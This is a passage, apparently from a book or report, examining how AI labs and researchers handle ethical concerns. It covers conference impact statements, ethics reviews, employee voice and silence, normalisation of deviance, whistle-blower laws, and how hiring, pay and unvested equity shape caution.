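Academic conferences can make reflection a condition of publication. In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both positive and negative consequences. Researchers could write that the requirement did not apply to very theoretical work. The organisers also introduced an ethics review for papers that reviewers flagged.

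*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, about one short paragraph. Around 10% of the papers effectively opted out, but the rate was 25% for papers on theory and only 2% for those on applications. The shortest statements were just the words "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that came before ChatGPT.

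Statements used "positive" and its synonyms 4.6 times on average, and "negative" and its synonyms 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" were about twice as common as synonyms of "limitation". These counts are crude, since an author can write that a method has no negative effects, and "positive" has technical meanings in mathematics. But *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021), a close reading of 300 statements, also found that some authors gave only positive consequences, despite the instructions. Others described a technical result, such as a more robust system, without explaining what it would mean for anybody outside the field. Some went into much more detail, and one paper worked through the consequences for parole decisions.

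Authors had reasons to keep their statements brief. According to the conference's guidance, no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement, but the call for papers warned that ethical concerns could lead to rejection. A frank account of possible harms might therefore attract an ethics review, while a bland paragraph carried little risk. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year. The respondents described the statement as a burden, and most had spent less than two hours on it.

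The requirement did get people to write about consequences. Almost none of the earlier papers that Birhane and colleagues analysed mentioned negative effects, whereas 75% of the theory papers in 2020 included some kind of impact statement, although their authors could have opted out. There is no evidence that the statements changed the research. Most authors probably wrote them shortly before the deadline, after they had already chosen between a design like A and one like B. A researcher might remember the exercise when starting the next project, but neither study followed the authors to find out.

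In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist on which authors report whether they have discussed potential negative impacts. Ashurst and colleagues recommended clearer guidance and better incentives, and cautioned that no one could judge from the first year what such a requirement might achieve.

The rules at major conferences still differed in 2025. NeurIPS rejected papers without a completed checklist, but authors could answer "no" to a question and explain why. ICML required an impact statement and supplied a standard sentence for authors who saw no consequences that needed highlighting. Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language and computing, required a limitations section and a checklist on responsible research. These rules apply only to people who submit papers, so a product team that publishes nothing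 can ignore them. In 2020, only 6% of the NeurIPS papers came entirely from industry.

### Ethics review before funding

Stanford University moved the reflection to an earlier stage. Under its Ethics and Society Review, researchers who apply to participating grant programmes must describe their project's risks to society and explain how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from different fields comments on the plan and may ask for changes. The university does not release the money until the review is complete, so researchers have a strong reason to take part, and they can still change the design easily.

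Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021) evaluated the first year of the scheme, in which the panel reviewed 41 proposals to a large AI grant programme. In a survey of researchers who had gone through the review, 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to submit future projects. These answers show no sign of the resentment that can lead to crowding out. However, the sample was small, so the true share who felt influenced could be anywhere between 37% and 77%. The researchers also judged the influence themselves, without a comparison group, and people who depend on a university for grants may hesitate to criticise its procedures.

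A company could copy the scheme by requiring a similar review before it allocates computing power to a project. The panel would then see the proposal while B was still an option and before anyone had spent a year on A. The need to protect commercial secrets would make outside reviewers harder to include, but an internal panel would depend on the same management as the project.

### Stories about a developer's own project

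Companies already ask developers to fill in assessments as part of responsible AI (RAI) work, which covers the fairness, safety, transparency and accountability of AI systems. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation with an active RAI team. The team provided templates, training and coaching, but data scientists largely ignored them. One group completed the templates after the fact, solely to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately replied that the project had none.

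The researchers suspected that these people had heard so many news stories about racist or sexist algorithms that they thought responsible AI concerned only race and gender. So the researchers built a tool that uses a language model to write short fictional stories about harm from the developer's own system. In one story, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The algorithm gives low priority to a lift that only one disabled employee uses, and he is trapped in it for hours. The tool looks for people whom developers tend to overlook, rewrites predictable plots and selects the most severe stories.

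To test the tool, Nahar and colleagues recruited 29 practitioners with an advertisement about evaluating machine learning in general, to avoid attracting only responsible AI enthusiasts. Each participant looked for possible harms in a project of their own, first without stories. For a second task, they received either two of the new stories or two that a language model wrote from a single simple prompt.

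| Stories in the second task | Minutes on first task | Minutes on second task | New categories of harm in second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a simple prompt | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.31 |
| From the new tool | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.38 |

Participants who saw the tool's stories spent about twice as long on the second task as the others did, and three times as long as they had spent on the first. The figure in the paper's introduction, ten times more time, does not match these results. One participant, who worked on code generation, said at the start that they did not really believe in responsible AI. After calling a story "very implausible", the participant conceded that the system could be biased toward code written by English speakers. A general argument about fairness would have been easier to dismiss, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict.

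Some of the difference probably came from how the study measured it. The tool's stories started from a list of harm types that overlapped with the categories the researchers later used to score the answers, so a participant could get credit for a new category by adapting a harm from the story. Extra time can reflect confusion as well as thought, and participants in both groups thought aloud while a researcher listened. The comparison between the two kinds of story is still informative because the researchers assigned them at random. The study gives less clear evidence of how much either kind improved on having no story, because everyone did the task without stories first.

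Severe stories could also lead a team to spend its three weeks preventing a dramatic failure while neglecting a duller, more probable one. The researchers chose these stories for their ability to hold attention and did not estimate how likely the events were. A language model acting as judge rated them slightly less relevant than the simpler stories. A lab could limit this risk by using the stories to start a list of possible harms, then estimating the likelihood and severity of each before choosing a design.

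Participants who already championed responsible AI found about as many harms with either kind of story, so the tool seems most useful for people whom voluntary training does not reach. It is uncertain whether the tool changes what people build. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had read the tool's stories described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or adding safety checks before training. Of the other three, one had changed nothing and two reported only intentions. People who had done something were presumably more likely to answer, and nobody verified the changes. Those who did nothing may have forgotten the stories or lacked the power to act on what they had noticed.

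## Raising concerns inside a company

After reading Nahar and colleagues' stories, some practitioners said they had added safety checks to their own projects. At a large company, though, a researcher who notices a problem usually needs others to agree before anything changes. Raising a concern or proposal with people who have the power to act on it is called voice, a term the economist Albert Hirschman used in 1970 for the alternative to leaving an organisation that one is unhappy with.

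Suppose a researcher notices that design A gives strange advice in very long conversations, which the launch tests don't cover. Before the team changes the design, the researcher has to mention the problem, someone with influence has to take it seriously, someone has to take on the job of dealing with it, and whoever controls the launch has to agree to the delay. To use invented figures, if a concern had an independent 70% chance of passing each of these four steps, only 24% of concerns would lead to a change. If more people spoke up and the first chance rose to 90%, the total would still be only 31%. A company can therefore encourage its staff to speak up and still ship the same products.

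Many software workers seem to notice ethical problems in their work. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that over half of 421 developers in a 2024 survey had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 217 software practitioners from many countries, in which 57% thought their employer's software raised ethical issues, though only 8% saw several. Both surveys cover software in general, so they are only a rough guide to AI researchers.

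### Why people keep quiet

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken asked why employees often don't tell their superiors about problems they know of. They argued that the cause is often the organisation rather than individual timidity. Managers who dislike negative feedback, or who assume that management knows best, tend to centralise decisions and give staff few ways to send criticism upwards. Employees then come to share the belief that speaking up is pointless and dangerous.

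That paper was theoretical. In 2003, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Their most common reason was fear of getting a bad reputation. Olson and colleagues' figures look more encouraging. Among respondents who saw ethical issues in their employer's software, only 19% said they rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues. The two results are compatible, because someone who usually speaks up may still remember one time they didn't.

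A researcher may stay silent because raising a concern seems futile or because it seems dangerous, and these problems call for different remedies. Let m again be the researcher's concern, q the chance that raising the problem changes the design, and k the personal downside of speaking up, such as annoying a manager. The researcher speaks up if qm > k. If m = 6, q = 0.24 and k = 2, then qm is 1.44 and the researcher says nothing. A more tolerant manager could solve this by lowering k to 1. The company could also solve it by acting on more concerns, since raising q to 0.5 would raise qm to 3.

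Staff whose job is to find ethical problems can face high personal risk when they raise them. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people about ethics work at technology companies, one of whom said that loudly calling for "more brakes" was risky. Another had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to discover a problem just before a launch and have to act as a whistle-blower, and he saw no protections for whistle-blowers. The researchers contacted over 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the interviews probably miss some of the people under the most pressure to keep quiet.

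Several of Ali and colleagues' participants thought that people from marginalised backgrounds ran greater risks. But in Olson and colleagues' survey, women were more likely than men to feel that their employer valued their opinions on ethics, and Black respondents were more likely to feel this than white respondents. The survey doesn't settle the question, because its two largest groups were white men from richer countries and Black women from Africa and other parts of the Global South, and differences between them could come from gender, race, country or type of employer.

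Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that nobody will punish or humiliate a member for speaking up. Amy Edmondson (1999) studied it in 51 teams at an American manufacturer. Members of teams with more of it reported asking for feedback and discussing mistakes more often, and teams that did so tended to get better performance ratings from outsiders. In an earlier study of hospital units, she had expected well-run nursing teams to make fewer drug errors, but their recorded error rates were higher, most likely because their nurses were more willing to report errors. An AI lab could similarly misread a rise in reported safety problems as a sign that a team had become careless.

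Lance Frazier and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples totaling over 22,000 people and found that psychological safety generally went together with learning and information sharing. Most of this evidence is correlational, and a successful team may feel safe because it is successful. In the inequality above, psychological safety lowers k, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what a researcher says.

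### How warning signs become normal

A team may also stop seeing a problem as worth mentioning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch because rubber rings sealing the joints of a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had first found damage to such a ring after a flight in 1981, although the design allowed for none. When damage appeared again on later flights, the engineers investigated, found an explanation and concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and eventually they came to expect some damage.

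Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. A group departs from its original standard, nothing terrible happens, and the group comes to accept the departure. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she used official documents, testimony and interviews to argue against the popular account that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Most people involved had followed the rules, and both engineers and managers had accepted the damage on earlier flights.

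The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The forecast was below freezing. Managers at NASA, the American space agency, challenged the evidence, which was thin. Rings had also been damaged on a warm day, and the engineers could not quantify the extra risk. At least one NASA engineer agreed with them but didn't say so during the conference call. Thiokol's managers then talked privately and withdrew the company's objection.

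OpenAI's expert testers were in a similar position in 2025, when they had only a feeling that the GPT-4o update was slightly off. In both cases, the people with doubts had to show that something was unsafe, instead of others having to show that it was safe. Past successes make this harder. Suppose a lab has released ten models without a full inspection and none has caused serious harm. If each release had a 10% chance of causing such harm, there would still be a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten would go well. Ten releases without serious harm therefore don't rule out a risk that many people would refuse to take.

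One accident can't show how often normalisation leads to disaster. Before an accident, normalisation can also look much the same as engineers learning from experience that some of their original limits were too strict. But the shuttle programme had a second case in 2003, when a piece of foam fatally damaged Columbia after foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights. The official investigation drew on Vaughan's work. A lab can take an easy precaution by writing down, before it sees any results, what result would delay a launch, and by requiring a new argument each time it relaxes that limit.

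### Concerns outside the scope

Colleagues sometimes decline to discuss a concern that a researcher raises. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) had three company teams and one group of activists, 16 people in all, play a card game about harms from AI. They then interviewed all but one of the players about how the game differed from discussions at work. Company staff said their teams limited ordinary discussions to whatever was in "scope", a limit that could exclude even a correct objection.

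Time pressure and a preference for problems with technical solutions narrowed the range of concerns people discussed. One participant said that engineers sometimes dismissed a harm as an edge case that would never happen. A busy team might respond the same way to a model's strange advice in very long conversations. When somebody at the same company mentioned the climate impact of large language models, colleagues replied that they had instructions to use the models. Internal ethics tools could also narrow discussion, because their set questions covered matters such as demographic data more than broader effects on society.

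Who was present also affected what people were willing to say. One participant would not have raised workplace surveillance or the exploitation of workers in front of managers. A woman without an engineering background said that if she disagreed with an engineer who had 20 years' experience, she wondered whether she was wrong. Another participant described company-wide presentations where a stream of enthusiastic messages and emojis made criticism harder. Such displays could also produce pluralistic ignorance, since people with doubts see only the enthusiasm of others. However, a superior's presence doesn't always silence people. One team that played the game with its manager reported that it could talk freely.

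Many teams refused to take part because the subject was sensitive, so the ones that agreed may have been unusually open. The researchers thought that games like this were unlikely to change products directly, though players might discover which colleagues shared their concerns. They also discuss earlier research on checklists by Michael Madaio and colleagues, in which some practitioners worried that raising fairness would get them labelled as troublemakers. A checklist could make raising it a normal part of the job. Ending the checklist with an open question, such as what else could go wrong, might keep this advantage while leaving room for problems its designers had not thought of.

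Some advocates choose their words to fit the scope. One of Ali and colleagues' participants rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, instead offering to help them make a better product. This is sensible, because Ethan Burris (2012) found that managers saw employees who challenged existing practice as less loyal than those who offered supportive suggestions, and were less likely to back the challengers' ideas. But the tactic works best when the safer design is also the better product. An advocate who has promised a better product will find it hard to defend B, the safer design, once the benchmark results favour A.

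### Whose job it is

Even a concern that everybody takes seriously can go unaddressed if nobody is responsible for it. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. One said that raising algorithmic fairness led to the question "Whose job is this?" Fourteen of the 26 worked on responsible AI without a team, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble getting credit for the work in performance reviews. In several companies, management created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

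Companies have since become better organised. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, many developers did not consider fairness or explainability relevant to their work, and checks for bias often depended on one enthusiast. Since 2023, studies have more often found dedicated roles, regular procedures for testing fairness, and documentation that counts toward some employees' performance targets. The evidence on awareness includes Emmanuelle Vaast's interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought their field had come to treat AI ethics as more important, and a change in the sample can't explain the result because the participants were the same.

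Training and organisational support have lagged behind. More than 120 of the 161 studies found that practitioners, even those whose job was responsible AI, often lacked the expertise for it. Some ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that a model was fair. Generative AI has made these gaps worse, because it is hard to define a fair answer when a system can write almost anything.

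More than 120 studies reported that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Responsible AI teams were understaffed and had to work to other people's deadlines, and some employees avoided the field because other work came with more resources. Start-ups had even less time and money for responsible AI than large companies. To win their managers' support, practitioners appealed to reputation, customers' wishes and especially regulation, which gave managers a reason to fund the work whatever their own views.

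Of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 people each, and only two included controlled experiments. The review can therefore show which problems practitioners keep describing, but there is almost no evidence on how much a new role or training course changes a finished product. People who work on responsible AI also have reason to notice obstacles to it. The count of more than 120 covers the whole period, so it doesn't show whether support is as poor now as it was in 2019.

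Dedicated roles can also lead other employees to assume that concerns are already being handled. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 product managers, who coordinate the people building a product and often set priorities, and a survey of 303 people in product management and related roles. One interviewee said that releases went through so many teams and so much bureaucracy that he trusted his colleagues to have approved the AI tool he was using. In the survey, 77% said that uncertainty about what responsibility looks like was a challenge for them or their team. Reorganisation can also disrupt the handling of a concern. One intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three bosses in three months, so a boss who had agreed to look into a problem might no longer be in charge by the time the answer was ready.

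### Who can stop a launch

Employees who look for problems in AI models can rarely delay a release. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff generally lacked the authority to demand changes and that teams often consulted them only between training a model and releasing it. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Teams that asked for advice at the design stage could use it to change direction, and ethics staff described these experiences as positive.

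Ordinary engineers face similar limits. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 in 2023. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve these concerns, because of company incentives or because they could not risk their jobs. The study concludes that helping engineers identify ethical problems is not enough if they lack the power to act on them.

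Among Olson and colleagues' respondents who saw ethical issues at work, 25% said they could rarely or never intervene. When asked how often sharing their views with senior colleagues had influenced the final product, 27% answered "rarely" or "never". People who shared their views more often also reported more influence (correlation of 0.59). This may be because speaking up is effective, or because people speak up more often where they have seen it work.

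Engineers and ethics staff tend to see product managers as the decision-makers. But the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior leaders, not as "gatekeepers" who can block a product on their own judgment. They also said that promotions depended on shipping products. A concern about A could therefore pass from the researcher to an ethics specialist and then to a product manager, each believing that somebody else has the power to act on it.

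Smith and colleagues compared what respondents said about their companies with what they said they did themselves, to see what helps. They looked at eight practices, including staff training, protecting private data, testing for bias and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

| Condition at the company | Lowest odds ratio among the eight practices | Highest odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
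| Commitment from leaders | 1.94 | 4.42 |
| Responsible AI principles | 1.83 (protecting data) | 7.06 (staff training) |
| Policy on generative AI | 2.20 (audits) | 14.44 (red teaming) |

An odds ratio of 14.44 means that people at companies with a policy have 14.44 times the odds of doing red teaming, not that they are 14 times as likely to do it, as the paper says. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of people without a policy did red teaming, their odds would be 5/95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, which correspond to a probability of 43%. People with a policy would then be about nine times as likely to do red teaming, which is still a large difference.

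Writing a policy is unlikely to produce an increase of that size by itself. The same people reported both the conditions and the practices, and a company that already cares about safety is more likely to have a policy and to do red teaming. Only 14% of respondents reported any red teaming, so the largest ratio depends on about 43 people. Many respondents also used generative AI at work without building it into products. None of the eight practices involved changing or delaying a design, so a product manager can complete the training, commission an audit and still ship A.

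One remedy is a right to stop a project. After their interviews, Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at which several groups proposed a veto for people at different levels, from individual employees with legal protection to committees and board members. Nobody could overrule a decision to stop. A veto would deal directly with the last of the four obstacles, but it could also block useful systems, and people might hesitate to use such a drastic power over a three-week delay. A lab could start by recording every concern with a named owner, a deadline and a written reason if the answer is no. Researchers could then see how often concerns led to changes, which they can't learn from any of the interview studies.

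### Contracts and internal channels at frontier labs

Researchers who can't resolve a concern inside a lab may consider going to a regulator or the public. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and the agreement barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, refused to sign and expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth, which made k in the earlier inequality very large for him.

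OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Within days, OpenAI dropped it and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise the company. The threat may still have kept people quiet, even if OpenAI never carried it out. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistle-blowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements also discouraged staff from talking to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

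In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection mainly covers illegal activity, and that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked that employees be free to go public if these channels failed. They accepted that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, which is the main objection to letting employees decide what to disclose.

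Some labs have met part of these requests. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline. The same month, Anthropic promised in its safety policy to let staff anonymously report possible breaches of that policy, and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistle-blowing policy.

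A company's written policy on raising concerns is weak evidence of how it treats employees who raise them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, sent board members a memo in 2023 that criticised the company's security. He later said that he was warned for sending it and that the memo was a major reason he was fired in 2024. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but colleagues who heard about the dispute may have concluded that going over a manager's head is risky.

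### Whistle-blower laws

Legislators have begun to address some of the same issues. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform senior officers and directors of reports every quarter. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The European Union applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act.

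| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (United States) | Employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, certain security flaws, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Still a proposal |
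| Whistle-blower directive and AI Act (European Union) | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Protection for such reports since August 2026 |

SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The federal bill would protect more people and would stop employers from making them sign away their rights. The European directive also protects employees who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

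So far, there is no well-documented case of an employee using any of these rules to change a model or delay its release. The European AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish annual summary figures on reports under SB 53. But successful reports may never become public, because both the employee and the company often have reasons to keep them confidential.

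These laws would seldom help in the choice between A and B. A is harder to inspect, but it is legal and nobody has found a catastrophic danger in it. SB 53 would probably not protect a researcher who told a regulator that B would have been better, and its definition of a covered employee may leave out most of the people who design models. The laws could still help indirectly if managers took internal warnings more seriously because they knew that an employee could lawfully report a grave one elsewhere. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it at an AI company.

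## Hiring, pay and resignation

A researcher whose warnings change nothing can also resign. As in the earlier example of a team under public condemnation, resignations can reduce the share of people who would choose design B even if nobody changes their mind. Hiring can likewise raise or lower that share. A lab's values therefore depend on who joins and leaves, as well as on how it persuades or rewards the people already there.

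### Attraction, selection and attrition

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations become more uniform through a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places where they expect to find others like themselves, employers choose applicants who resemble existing staff, and employees who do not fit tend to leave.

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 30 of whom are cautious, meaning they would usually choose B. Each year, 20% of the cautious researchers and 10% of the others leave. In the first year the lab loses 6 cautious researchers and 7 others, so it has 13 places to fill. The table shows how many cautious researchers it would have if it always hired back up to 100.

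| Cautious share of new hires | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 25.3 | 21.5 | 18.4 |
| Same as among the staff who stayed | 30 | 27.6 | 25.3 | 23.1 |
| 30% | 30 | 27.9 | 26.2 | 24.7 |
| 50% | 30 | 30.5 | 30.9 | 31.3 |

To keep 30 cautious researchers, 6 of the lab's 13 new hires, or 46%, would need to be cautious, so recruiting from a pool that is 30% cautious isn't enough. Growth makes hiring matter more. If the lab doubled to 200 people in the first year and only 10% of the newcomers were cautious, the cautious share would drop to 18%.

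The rates are invented, and the evidence for the model itself is mixed. *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues) compared about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that managers in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality* (Denton, 1999) found that employees' personalities varied less the longer they had been with an organisation. Both results fit the model, but people may also grow alike by working together. The evidence for attraction is weaker. In *Do People Make the Place?*, people chose between job offers from two organisations. Of the needs measured, only the need for achievement differed between those who chose one organisation and those who chose the other.

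Colleagues can also have similar personalities for other reasons. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) points out that people with different personalities choose different occupations, so a study that ignores occupation may overstate the effect of personality. It also reports that diverse workforces tend to have more conflict and turnover, but that researchers have linked diversity to innovation and better strategic decisions. A lab without cautious researchers might have less conflict but make worse decisions about when to release a model.

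### Wages for work that people consider immoral

A lab's reputation can affect who applies and how much they want to be paid. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) compared wages in Swiss industries with people's ratings of how immoral those industries were. Wages were about 7% to 15% higher in industries rated one standard deviation more immoral, depending on which industries the researchers included and who rated them. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and experience, but industries like tobacco and weapons may pay more for other reasons.

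They therefore ran a laboratory experiment with 240 participants. Each first played a dice game in which they could lie for money at the expense of another player and a malaria charity. About 28% lied for gain. Participants then competed for jobs advising a client. In some groups, the job was to recommend the one option out of ten that would cost the client and the charity money, while claiming it was the best. In the other groups, the recommended option was harmless.

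Almost everyone applied for the harmless job. For the dishonest job, people who had lied for gain in the dice game requested a wage 91% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest. The dishonest job paid 2.58 francs more on average, a large premium given that the predicted wage for either job was under 3 francs.

Participants who refused the dishonest job may have hoped that it would go unfilled. In a second experiment, with 354 participants, refusing could not leave the job undone because a computer filled any vacancies. The job involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, which opposes stricter gun laws. Workers could give up 0.20 francs to reduce the shift in donations by a third. Someone who cared only about the consequences should have taken the job and paid for the reduction. Yet the more honest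 participants were 21.5 percentage points less likely to hold the job.

The harmful job did more harm without honest types in it. Across this job and a beneficial version of it, honest types paid to improve the outcome 40% of the time, compared with 16% for the others. By a rough calculation, replacing one of the others in the harmful job with an honest type would have reduced the expected shift in donations by about 8% of its maximum. This is a small gain, but the experiment's design limited how much good any worker could do.

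The experiments suggest that a lab with a bad reputation will deter some of the people who would have made its systems safer. A safety mission may prevent this loss, but it won't necessarily attract unusually conscientious people. Honest and dishonest participants were about equally likely to work in the beneficial job, which paid no less than a neutral one. But the participants were deciding over a few francs, on tasks that most of them considered wrong, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether frontier work is harmful. A person who never lies may still be careless about testing.

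### What a social mission does to recruitment and conduct

Another experiment gives employers more reason to advertise a mission. Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List started a real company that paid people to analyse images from Google Street View. Its clients included Uber, according to the radio station WFAE (2019). The economists offered either $11 or $15 an hour and varied whether they advertised the work as socially oriented. Among more than 1,100 job seekers, the social message increased applications by 25%, about as much as a 36% pay rise. It also attracted people who were more productive and did better work.

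Burbano (2016) likewise found in *Social responsibility messages and worker wage requirements* that workers in online labour markets would accept less money from a socially responsible employer, and that this preference was stronger among the highest performers. A lab with a safety mission might therefore recruit able researchers for less money. But able researchers aren't necessarily cautious, and their productivity can also help them finish design A sooner. A lab that wants people who will choose design B has to look for that separately, for example by asking applicants about a time they delayed their own project to fix a risk.

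For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2020) hired more than 1,500 workers and introduced a social responsibility programme for some of them. The programme increased the number of workers who shirked their main duties by 24%, so if 20 in 100 would have shirked anyway, about 25 did with the programme. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere. This doesn't contradict List's experiment with Hedblom and Hickman, because a mission can attract better workers and still make some of them less careful once they are hired.

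A researcher at a safety-focused lab might feel that working there already contributes to safety, and so see less need to spend three weeks on B. There is a hint of the same problem in the Swiss experiment. Workers chose to pay for a better outcome 34% of the time in the harmful job but only 17% of the time in the beneficial one, although the harmful job's higher wage may explain much of the difference.

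However, the evidence for moral licensing in general has weakened. A meta-analysis of 91 studies by Irene Blanken and colleagues (2015) put the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations, but Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) obtained estimates between −0.05 and 0.18 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) found the opposite effect in a survey of full-time American workers, who said they would be less willing to lie to an employer that did good. List and Momeni observed behaviour, which is stronger evidence than stated intentions, but shirking on a short job is not much like choosing a design. As a precaution, a lab can review designs just as strictly even when it trusts the team's motives.

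### Retention and unvested equity

Outsiders can estimate how long researchers stay at a lab, but not how cautious they are. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire used career data to estimate two-year retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. Some may have preferred Anthropic's approach to safety, but others may have expected more interesting work or a faster rise in the company's value. If cautious researchers move from one lab to another, the first lab becomes less cautious and the second more so, but the total number of cautious researchers stays the same.

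Competition for staff has made pay very high. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, which a Meta executive disputed. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would not raise individual salaries to match Meta's offers and that many of its employees had turned Meta down. Their refusals fit the finding that people will accept less pay for a mission, but Anthropic's shares were rising quickly, so staying might also have paid better.

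Much of this pay is equity, a stake in the company that vests, meaning that employees earn it gradually by staying. Many companies set a minimum period before any of it vests. Suppose a researcher receives equity worth $4 million, which vests evenly over four years with a minimum of six months. A researcher who leaves after four months gets nothing, and gives up the $500,000 in equity that would have vested two months later. If the company triples in value, that equity would be worth $1.5 million.

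Researchers with unvested equity lose it if they resign or are fired, which raises k, the personal downside of speaking up. In the attrition example, unvested equity could keep cautious researchers in the lab while making them less willing to argue for B. High retention is therefore ambiguous evidence about a lab's safety culture. Vested equity can also discourage criticism, because a former employee who damages the company's reputation may reduce the value of their own shares. OpenAI's old departure agreements added the threat of losing the vested equity itself.

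A company can reduce these pressures by shortening the minimum period or letting staff sell shares regularly. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI cut its minimum from a year to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December. OpenAI apparently aimed to attract recruits, but the change also made it cheaper for a new employee to leave on principle.

### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

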